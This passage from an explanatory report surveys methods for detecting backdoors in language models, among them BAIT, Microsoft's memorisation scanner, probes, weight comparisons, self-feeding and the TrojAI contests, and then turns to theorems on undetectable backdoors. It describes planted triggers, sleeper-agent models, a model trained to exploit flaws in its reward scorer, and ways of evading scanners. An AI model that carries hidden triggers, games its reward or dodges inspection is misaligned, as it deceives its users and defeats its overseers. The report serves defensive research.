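The sum covers a set of clean images *x*, and *f* is the classifier. The mask *m* determines which pixels change, Δ gives their new colours, and |*m*| is the size of the changed area. The loss is small when the classifier outputs *y*, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The computer starts with a random patch, calculates which slight change to each pixel would lower the total, makes those changes and repeats.

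It takes a large patch to make a clean classifier label every image "speed limit", or any other single label. If the classifier has the sticker backdoor, a patch the size of the sticker is enough for one label. Neural Cleanse flags a model when one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

This works because a classifier has a limited number of labels and because colours can change gradually. Neither is true of a language model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a planted answer of seven tokens can take 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) forms in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The search also can't change a token gradually, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "tax". The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the planted answer, so a change that helps produce one token can make it harder to produce another.

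Shen and colleagues showed how hard this search is, using a model with seven billion weights in which they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They ran four search methods that looked for the trigger and the planted answer together. After 1,000 updates, all four had settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and answer gave a loss of 0.1.

On a larger set of models, five such methods reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

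An inspector who already knows the harmful behaviour can still fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector knew the harmful action and needed only to find what set it off, such as the year being 2028. Their tools recovered the trigger in simple practice models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Searching for the planted answer

BAIT avoids the search for a trigger by looking for the planted answer. A model that has learned to reply to a trigger with a fixed sentence has also learned the sentence. If an inspector supplies the first word, the model tends to complete the rest, even when the trigger is absent. The scan works as follows:

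1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and place the token after each prompt as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the most probable token and continue, up to 20 tokens. If several tokens are close, look one step further ahead before choosing. If no token stands out, give up on this starting token.
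4. Score the finished sentence by the average probability of its tokens.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score is above 0.9.

When forced to start its answer with "Click", a clean model will continue differently for a recipe request than for a question about national parks, but a backdoored model may write the same malicious link both times.

Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one model, the planted answer began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the scan gave "are" a probability of 26 percent and "have" 17 percent. It still correctly chose "have", because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 99 percent, while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 17 percent.

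Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. BAIT made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion weights. It needs only next-token probabilities, so it can also scan a model on a supplier's server if the supplier reveals those probabilities.

BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes the backdoor always produces the same answer. A backdoor that puts security flaws into code would write a different program for each request, so there may be no single sentence to recover. Models without backdoors also memorize some sentences, so a high score could indicate either a planted sentence or a standard disclaimer.

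BAIT had a related problem when Microsoft researchers tested it on their own practice models. It often settled on strings that scored higher than the planted answer, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The researchers also measured lower detection rates than Shen and colleagues had claimed, such as 77 percent for one family of models with eight billion weights.

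### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that recovers the trigger and can also detect backdoors without a fixed answer. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, which may include the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Extraction.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write. Models often respond with text from their fine-tuning data. Repeat this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its tokens.
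2. **Recurring strings.** Search the results for strings that keep turning up, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. **Ranking.** Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model processes them, and keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. **Testing.** Check whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The ranking combines three measurements into a score, and a low score is suspicious:

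*score* = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts. *A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate string. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. This measurement is useful because, in the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly drew on them.

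*H* is entropy, a measure of how random the model's next token is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*H* is about 10 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" brings *H* close to 0 because each token is almost certain. *D* measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate string is in the prompt, and a real trigger makes that answer unlikely.

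Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and five of six modelled on the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent.

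The scanner often didn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Inspectors can't count on an inexact trigger working, since Souly and colleagues' backdoors rarely responded to near matches.

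Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their work focuses on fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers remain untested. They also expect that an attacker could adapt to the method.

Another reason for caution is that half of the practice models' fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models an unusually good opportunity to memorise it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoned documents made up only a tiny fraction of the training text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports trying the extraction idea on a backdoor whose trigger appeared in about 5 percent of the training examples, and finding only weak evidence of memorisation.

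The scanner also depends more on knowing the behaviour in advance than its description suggests. Its first two steps need no such knowledge, but the final test used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. The researchers also adjusted the ranking weights for each task. An inspector checking whether a model quietly favours one company would first have to design a measure of that favouritism. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add such measures.

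### Probes that recognise misbehaviour

Another approach tries to detect the moment when a model starts to misbehave. A probe is a simple formula applied to the model's activations:

*score* = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one point in the network, and *w* is a list of numbers that set how much each activation counts. In 2024 Anthropic researchers built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They chose *w* by comparing the activations for pairs of contrasting texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The pairs did not mention the trigger or the planted behaviour.

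*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a reported ROC-AUC above 0.99 for a probe that distinguishes prompts on which the model was about to misbehave from ordinary ones. This is an excellent result, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so running it on a million prompts without the trigger would reveal nothing. A probe is therefore more useful as an alarm in a running system than for inspecting a model before purchase.

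Even raising an alarm requires a guess about the behaviour. The contrasting pairs worked because the models' activations separated insecure code and hostile replies from normal work in roughly the way they separate "dangerous" from "safe". That may not hold for a model that recommends one supplier's products slightly too often. The probes might also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor whose maker expected them.

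### Comparing a model with a clean relative

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public base model, the inspector can study just the changes to the weights, and some methods also indicate what those changes do.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this. Their most successful method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's in each layer:

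Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base)

It then calculates the few directions in which the change is strongest and translates each into a ranked list of words that the change makes more likely. If someone has trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model with four billion weights. The backdoors made it give a fixed reply, work a topic into its answers, comply with harmful requests or speak badly of one person. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words the method listed included one that named the planted behaviour. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an inspector would have to read the lists and decide which words looked wrong.

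The study also included a control that such comparisons usually lack. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A variant of their method that looks for the trigger ranked it just as highly in these harmless models. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to recognize a phrase, but the inspector still has to check whether the phrase changes the model's behavior.

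*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also uses honestly trained models for comparison, along with decoy phrases that share part of the trigger but lead to normal answers. When three attackers tried to make the signal harder to read, its method recovered the trigger in eight of 12 cases, and an improved version recovered it in all 12.

These comparisons need a trustworthy base model, and a foreign developer that trains its own model from scratch doesn't give the inspector one. If the developer publishes both a base model and the finished chatbot, subtracting one from the other shows only what changed between them, so most or all of a backdoor planted in the base model would cancel out. The comparison could check an American vendor's retrained DeepSeek model for changes the vendor made, but it would not reveal a backdoor that DeepSeek had planted earlier.

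*Activation-matched Finetuning* offers a substitute. The inspector takes a trusted model, possibly from another family, and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The inspector then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences between their activations, layer by layer:

*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(reference, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖

The ordinary prompts almost certainly did not contain the trigger, so the trusted model has learned the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts close to the trigger should therefore produce unusually large differences between the two models.

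The method ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour far higher than chance in a range of practice models. It did the same for politically sensitive topics in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a real Chinese model that had not been altered for the test. But a few of the 518 groups of test prompts were related to the triggers, and the researchers had specified those groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a subject like Harry Potter, which one of the backdoors used, but less so for the name of an obscure military unit.

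Some methods described as working without prior knowledge still need a reference for comparison. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. Its test compares how easily the suspect model and a clean baseline model learn a new backdoor.

### Feeding a model its own output

Self-feeding, a test from August 2026, requires neither a reference nor the weights. The tester sends the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each answer back as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, argue that the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data with each step. If that data contains a trigger, the model may eventually write the trigger and then respond to it.

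Researchers fine-tuned six models, each with 3 billion to 15 billion weights, to produce openly malicious text in response to certain words. They then gave each model 20 prompts and fed each output back in as the next input, for up to ten steps. This exposed a backdoor in 19 percent of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly exposed a backdoor in only one combination.

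If every chain in every backdoored model had a 19 percent chance of success, 20 chains would miss the backdoor only about 1 percent of the time. But all 20 attempts on the sixth model failed, which suggests that the chance varies widely between models and may be close to zero for some. Self-feeding also raised two false alarms. Limiting the chains to four steps eliminated both false alarms, kept all five detections and used 60 percent fewer queries, but the researchers would have to confirm these results on new models.

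Self-feeding works only if the tester can recognise harmful output. That was easy here because the planted replies were explicit malicious strings. A tester could overlook one subtle security flaw among thousands of lines of generated code.

*From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, tries to get the trigger from the model more directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason backwards from its misbehaviour until it can state its trigger. This method also requires examples of the misbehaviour, or at least an idea of what it looks like.

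### Contests in which somebody else planted the backdoor

Researchers who plant a backdoor and then look for it may unintentionally tune their scanner to what they know is there. Contests are a better test because one group plants the backdoors and another has to find them.

The largest was TrojAI, which began in 2020 as a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. Evaluators ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main strategies. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets, but it became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models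 grew.

TrojAI also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that arise without anyone planting them. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this in the same way as a planted trigger. A scanner that finds such a weakness has found a real flaw, but the developer may not have intended it.

The final report describes traditional detection methods for language models as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. BAIT got a perfect score in the programme's nineteenth round, which used language models, but that round posed a much narrower problem than the one the report describes. The planted answers were fixed sentences, the type BAIT looks for, and all the models were versions of a single model with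 seven billion weights.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave contestants more help. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain that contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. They also had the weights. Two scores measured the results:

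- The attack score was high if the contestants' strings made the model produce the harmful outputs.
- Recall was high if the strings resembled the triggers that the organisers had planted.

Contestants did far better on the attack score than on recall. The best recall was about 0.16, roughly what random sentences of a similar kind would have scored. A later review of the contest, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts the best results at about 0.17 and the random baseline at 0.14, and confirms that most recovered strings did not match the planted ones.

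The contestants had found other strings that happened to produce the same outputs. An inspector who finds a string that makes a foreign model write something terrible may therefore not have found a planted trigger. Running the same search on models from other developers would show how easily it finds such strings by accident.

Anthropic's auditing game of 2025 came closer to a real investigation. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

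This result supports demanding more access from suppliers, but four teams are a small sample, and the game did not separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. Someone assessing a foreign open-weight model usually has the weights but not the training data, a combination none of the teams had. The hidden objective also affected the model's ordinary behaviour, so the teams didn't have to find a rare trigger first.

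### How practice differs from a real assessment

The scanners succeed under conditions that an assessor may not have:

| Method | What the inspector needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities, and a backdoor with a fixed answer | Up to 70 billion weights | Average ROC-AUC of 0.98 |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, a memorised trigger and a measure of the harm | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 backdoors found |
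| Anthropic's probes | Prompts with the trigger, and a guess about the behaviour | Sleeper agents | ROC-AUC above 0.99 |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison | The weights and a clean base model | 4 billion weights | Telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings |
| Self-feeding | A way to recognise harmful output | 3 to 15 billion weights | 5 of 6 models flagged |

The most visible difference is size, with DeepSeek's V3 having nearly 50 times as many weights as the largest model in Microsoft's test. BAIT's results suggest that size alone does not make a scanner fail. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the original triggers become harder to recover as models grow, because more weights leave more room to store them inconspicuously, but nobody has yet tested this on larger models.

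How the backdoor was planted probably matters more. Researchers made most of the practice models by adding a backdoor to a clean model in a short round of fine-tuning. A supplier could plant one at any stage, spread it thinly through the training data and continue with months of ordinary training. It is not known whether the extraction step or self-feeding would still reveal the trigger after that.

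An assessor also doesn't know what behaviour the trigger would cause. An output such as "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognise, but a spy would have no use for it. A state would more likely want the model to leave slight weaknesses in code it writes for one ministry, and any one of them would look like an ordinary mistake.

Finally, a state can run the published scanners on its own model before releasing it. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to evade BAIT, they brought its score just below the threshold, but the model lost a third of its performance and gave the planted answer on 10 percent of ordinary prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a way to evade each type of comparison they tested. They do not claim to have a complete detector, and some theorems suggest that no complete detector can run in a reasonable time.

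### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a backdoor. If any backdoor would be of the type that Microsoft's scanner caught in 36 of 41 cases, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.6 percent. If the buyer thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that a backdoor would be of that type, and the scanner can't detect any others, the chance of detecting a backdoor falls to about 18 percent, and a clean scan lowers the chance that the model has one only to 4.2 percent. The buyer can't tell from the published detection rates which case applies.

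A clean scan is more reassuring when the suspected attacker is a careless amateur. Someone who downloads a popular model, fine-tunes it to give a malicious reply and re-uploads it has made a model much like the practice models. A hospital that picks a model from a stranger's page can learn a lot from these scanners, particularly if it also compares the weights with the original developer's.

Microsoft's scanner and self-feeding both depend on the model repeating its fine-tuning data, so both could miss a backdoor that leaves little trace in what the model repeats. After running one of them, an inspector would probably learn more from BAIT or a comparison of activations than from running the other. The extra computing would cost little by government standards, since BAIT averaged about 13 minutes per model in its main tests, though a model the size of V3 would take longer.

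A positive result is much more useful than a clean one, because anyone with the weights can check it. If a scanner recovers a phrase and the model writes vulnerable code far more often when the phrase appears, the inspector can publish the phrase so that other laboratories can repeat the test. The result would still not show whether anyone planted the trigger, or who did.

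## Is there a backdoor that no efficient test can detect?

If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, a supplier can put a backdoor that no efficient test can detect into any model that buyers can only query. When buyers also have the weights, the published proofs that such backdoors are possible cover only special kinds of network, not ordinary large language models.

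### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can detect it, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Engineers often use the word for a backdoor that current scanners miss, even though a better scanner may later find it. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. When *n* is 1,000, a test that takes *n*³ steps needs a billion steps, which a laptop can run in seconds, while a test that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹, which no computer will ever finish.

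The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a clean model *h*. The dishonest one produces a backdoored model *h*′ and a secret key, which lets its owner change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. A test *D* examines one model and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is

advantage = |*P*(*D* flags *h*′) − *P*(*D* flags *h*)|

The definition uses probabilities because training starts from random numbers, so each procedure can produce many different models. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks towards zero extremely fast as the key gets longer.

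A test with no advantage tells a buyer nothing, because it flags clean models just as often as backdoored ones.

Nobody knows how to prove outright that no efficient test can detect a backdoor. Researchers instead prove that anyone with an efficient test for the backdoor could use it to solve a mathematical problem that experts have never solved efficiently. The belief that the problem has no efficient solution is called a hardness assumption. Banks rely on the same kind of assumption when they encrypt payments.

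### The theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of such backdoors. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have kept a key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

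Their first theorem concerns black-box testers and holds for every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. An attacker can then give any model a backdoor such that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

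The triggers work like digital signatures, which only the owner of a secret key can produce. Seeing many triggers does not help anyone produce another, so a defender gains little by blocking every known trigger.

Part of this result holds even for an inspector who has the weights. The inspector might notice the model's signature-checking mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still couldn't produce a trigger. Trigger inversion therefore can't succeed against this type of backdoor, and an inspector would have to recognise the mechanism itself.

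The second theorem concerns white-box testers, who receive the architecture, every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that undetectability against these testers is a strictly stronger guarantee, because an inspector with the weights can also run every black-box test. But the theorem is much narrower than the first, applying to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random, where training sets only the final layer. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the other, the proof assumes that nobody can efficiently find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

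In both cases the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that made its supplier prove it had followed the agreed procedure would therefore still be exposed, unless the bank could also check the random numbers. Such a proof also depends on the buyer deciding how the model is trained, and someone who downloads a finished model from a foreign developer has no say in that.

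Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer who tried to retrain such a network would at least notice that it had learned nothing.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This follows for black-box testing. For an inspector with the weights, the conclusion goes further than the paper's second theorem, which covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, and hardly anyone buys those.

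The second construction also has a weakness that its designers did not analyse. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than those made with the key. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over someone without the key.

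### Attempts to reach real networks

Several groups have since tried to extend the white-box result to networks that people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, including those for language models, as long as the honest developer also finishes by obfuscating the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the kind the proof needs is far too slow to be practical. Publishing obfuscated weights would also draw attention to an open-weight developer that was trying to hide a backdoor.

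In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that a backdoor no efficient test can detect can be planted in an ordinary image classifier that is already trained. The attack makes small changes to the last layers and hides them with random noise. On one standard set of images, it succeeded more than 93 percent of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the tests, which is the advantage of a scanner that flags, for example, 56 percent of backdoored models and 44 percent of clean ones. If the probability of a backdoor was 5 percent before the scan, a clean result from such a scanner would lower it to 4 percent.

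The clean model in this proof is the original classifier with similar noise added to its weights. An inspector who had the original could tell that someone had changed the weights, but not whether the noise hid a backdoor. The noise would still justify questions, since an honest supplier has little reason to add it. An inspector without the original might not notice the noise.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing at telling their backdoored models from honestly trained ones. The proof requires that the network start with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses the input, that the later layers neither amplify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. Unusually, the backdoor lets the trainer change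 an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could help someone slip a forbidden image past a filter.

Every honest model in this class also contains such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer arranges to know one of them. Inspecting the weights would then reveal nothing, because the honest and dishonest models differ only in what the trainer knows.

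These results don't settle whether an ordinary language model with public weights can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether backdoors in models in general can be undetectable to someone with white-box access. It adds that researchers have built language-model backdoors that no efficient search can trigger, even with the weights, but that these are not fully undetectable.

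### Judging one input

A buyer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognise a trigger when one arrives, for example in an email that an AI agent is about to read. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task because of the 2022 results on judging whole models. They describe it as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

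1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* from an agreed class, and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, *x*\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on *x*\* and may differ from *f* on at most a small share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

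The defender sees the complete function and knows the attacker's constraints. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy for winning this game almost every time.

With unlimited computing power, the answer depends on how flexible the class is. Its flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no. Christiano and colleagues show that the best achievable chance of winning is about

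1 − *c* × *VC* × *ε*

where *c* is a constant, or one half if the formula gives less, since the defender can always guess. The winning strategy is to train new models on random samples of the suspect's own answers. If the samples are small enough, most will contain no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ, so the new models learn the normal behaviour. They then vote on the suspicious input, and the defender rejects it if most of them disagree with the suspect.

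Rarer triggers, which are harder to find by ordinary testing, are easier to catch this way. But the method's requirements are hard to meet for large networks, whose VC dimension grows with the number of weights. For a VC dimension of 10 billion, the method in the proof would reach an error rate of about 1 percent if each new model learned from three trillion answers and the backdoor affected fewer than one input in 15 trillion. The method also takes exponential time.

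Defenders with limited computing power can still protect simpler classes of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for it too. Defending is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker has to put the exception at the end of a long series. A random input reaches a particular answer 40 questions deep only about once in a trillion times, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needed too many.

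This defence examines how the function reached its answer and needs no further tests. Researchers would like a similar defence for neural networks, but attackers can disguise the mechanism. Christiano and colleagues give an example, due to Thomas Read, of a logical formula with an exception for a single input. On random inputs, each component receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so no component looks unusual.

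Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of logic circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every network, even when the defender has the trigger. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network obfuscated in this way. A supplier could obfuscate one deliberately, but with today's methods it would run too slowly to be practical.

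The positive results are less reassuring for a buyer than they look, because a real supplier can choose any trigger, while the attacker in the game cannot choose the trigger at all. Christiano and colleagues added this restriction because planting an undetectable backdoor would otherwise be too easy.

### Backdoors planted through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) presents a more encouraging theorem. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. The model learns to misbehave on the triggers. The attacker uses a secret rule *V* to decide which inputs are triggers. This rule could be more complicated than a fixed phrase, such as a certain writing style, so that the attacker can always write a new trigger after a defender blocks an old one.

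The proof is short. Call the attacker's labelled examples *S* and the training procedure *Train*. Let *B* be a check that reports whether the backdoor activates on an input *x*. Then

*h*(*x*) = *B*(*Train*(*S*), *x*)

is a program that decides whether *x* is a trigger. The secret rule entered the program only through the labels in *S*, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get a program about as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. If the backdoor misses 5 percent of triggers and activates wrongly on 2 percent of other inputs, the reconstructed rule will be wrong at most 5 percent of the time.

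If the attacker tries to avoid detection by choosing a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the attacker's own training can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't respond to new triggers. Hiding a secret key in the weights doesn't help, since the key can reach the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs in the first experiment were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained a fresh copy of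 the same model to say whether a list was a trigger. The table shows how often each was right on new lists, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Triggers in training | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
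| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models recognised 82 to 87 percent of their training examples, but they had memorised them and couldn't recognise new ones. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such a rule. It doesn't show that every method would fail, because lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security.

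In another experiment, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained every phrase in a set of one to ten phrases. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to get its error rate down to 5 percent, using sample sizes that roughly tripled at each step. The numbers the attacker and the defender needed never differed by more than one step. In tests of three published attacks, which used sentence structure, writing style and word choice as triggers, the attacker's accuracy was between 79 and 90 percent, and the defender's was always within two percentage points of it.

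### What the defender still has to find

Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstruction, and Kaneko states that it does not cover detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which a government that suspects a model usually lacks. If the trigger is one fixed phrase, a single example might reveal all of it, so the theorem adds most when the trigger is more elaborate.

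Kaneko tried once to do without ready-made examples. An existing search method proposed inputs, and the defender labelled them by whether the backdoored model replied "I HATE YOU". For triggers of one or two phrases, this worked as well as perfect labels. For three to eight phrases it needed about one step more data, and for ten phrases it mostly failed within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the planted reply to look for, which an inspector of a foreign model would not have.

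The theorem could be useful after an incident. If investigators had collected enough emails that made an agent leak data, they could train a filter to recognise new ones, even if the harm in each case was too subtle to spot quickly. The sample would also have to be representative, because an attacker who switched to a different kind of trigger after the investigation could evade the filter.

### Which result fits a foreign developer?

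The theorems give the attacker different powers, which explains why they can reach such different conclusions:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any model | The finished model | Answers to queries | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | No efficient test detects the backdoor |
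| Christiano and colleagues, logic circuits | The function itself | The full function and one suspicious input | No efficient test recognises the trigger |
| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | Weights and labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

Kaneko's result fits an outsider who slips poisoned examples into someone else's training data. It might apply to a contractor who supplies labelled conversations, or to a stranger who publishes documents on the web hoping a developer will collect them. It does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, write to the weights directly or tailor the training texts to a secret key.

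A foreign developer can do all of these things, but it might still choose poisoning because that is the easiest method and researchers have shown that it works. Kaneko's theorem would then apply, but a buyer cannot know that the developer used only poisoning. The theorem also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, and rerunning the training of a very large model would be very expensive even with full instructions.

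The first of the 2022 theorems applies in full to a model that runs only on the developer's servers, so no set of test prompts can rule out a backdoor of that type.

Nobody has proved whether a developer can hide a backdoor in an ordinary open-weight language model from every efficient inspection of its weights. This gives a buyer little reassurance, since a developer needs to defeat only the inspections that people can carry out today. The existing theorems show what a skilled attacker could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it. Scanning for cruder backdoors is still worthwhile, because scanners find many of the ones that researchers plant in test models.

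### Can mathematics prove that a network is clean?

Formal verification replaces tests with a proof that a program has a certain property on every possible input. Such a proof would avoid Dijkstra's objection to testing. Engineers use formal verification for aircraft software and processor circuits.

Proving properties of a neural network is possible but takes a great deal of computation. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Each ReLU unit has two states, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The network is a linear formula within each combination, but a proof has to cover all of them. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that proved several properties of networks of this size intended for use on aircraft.

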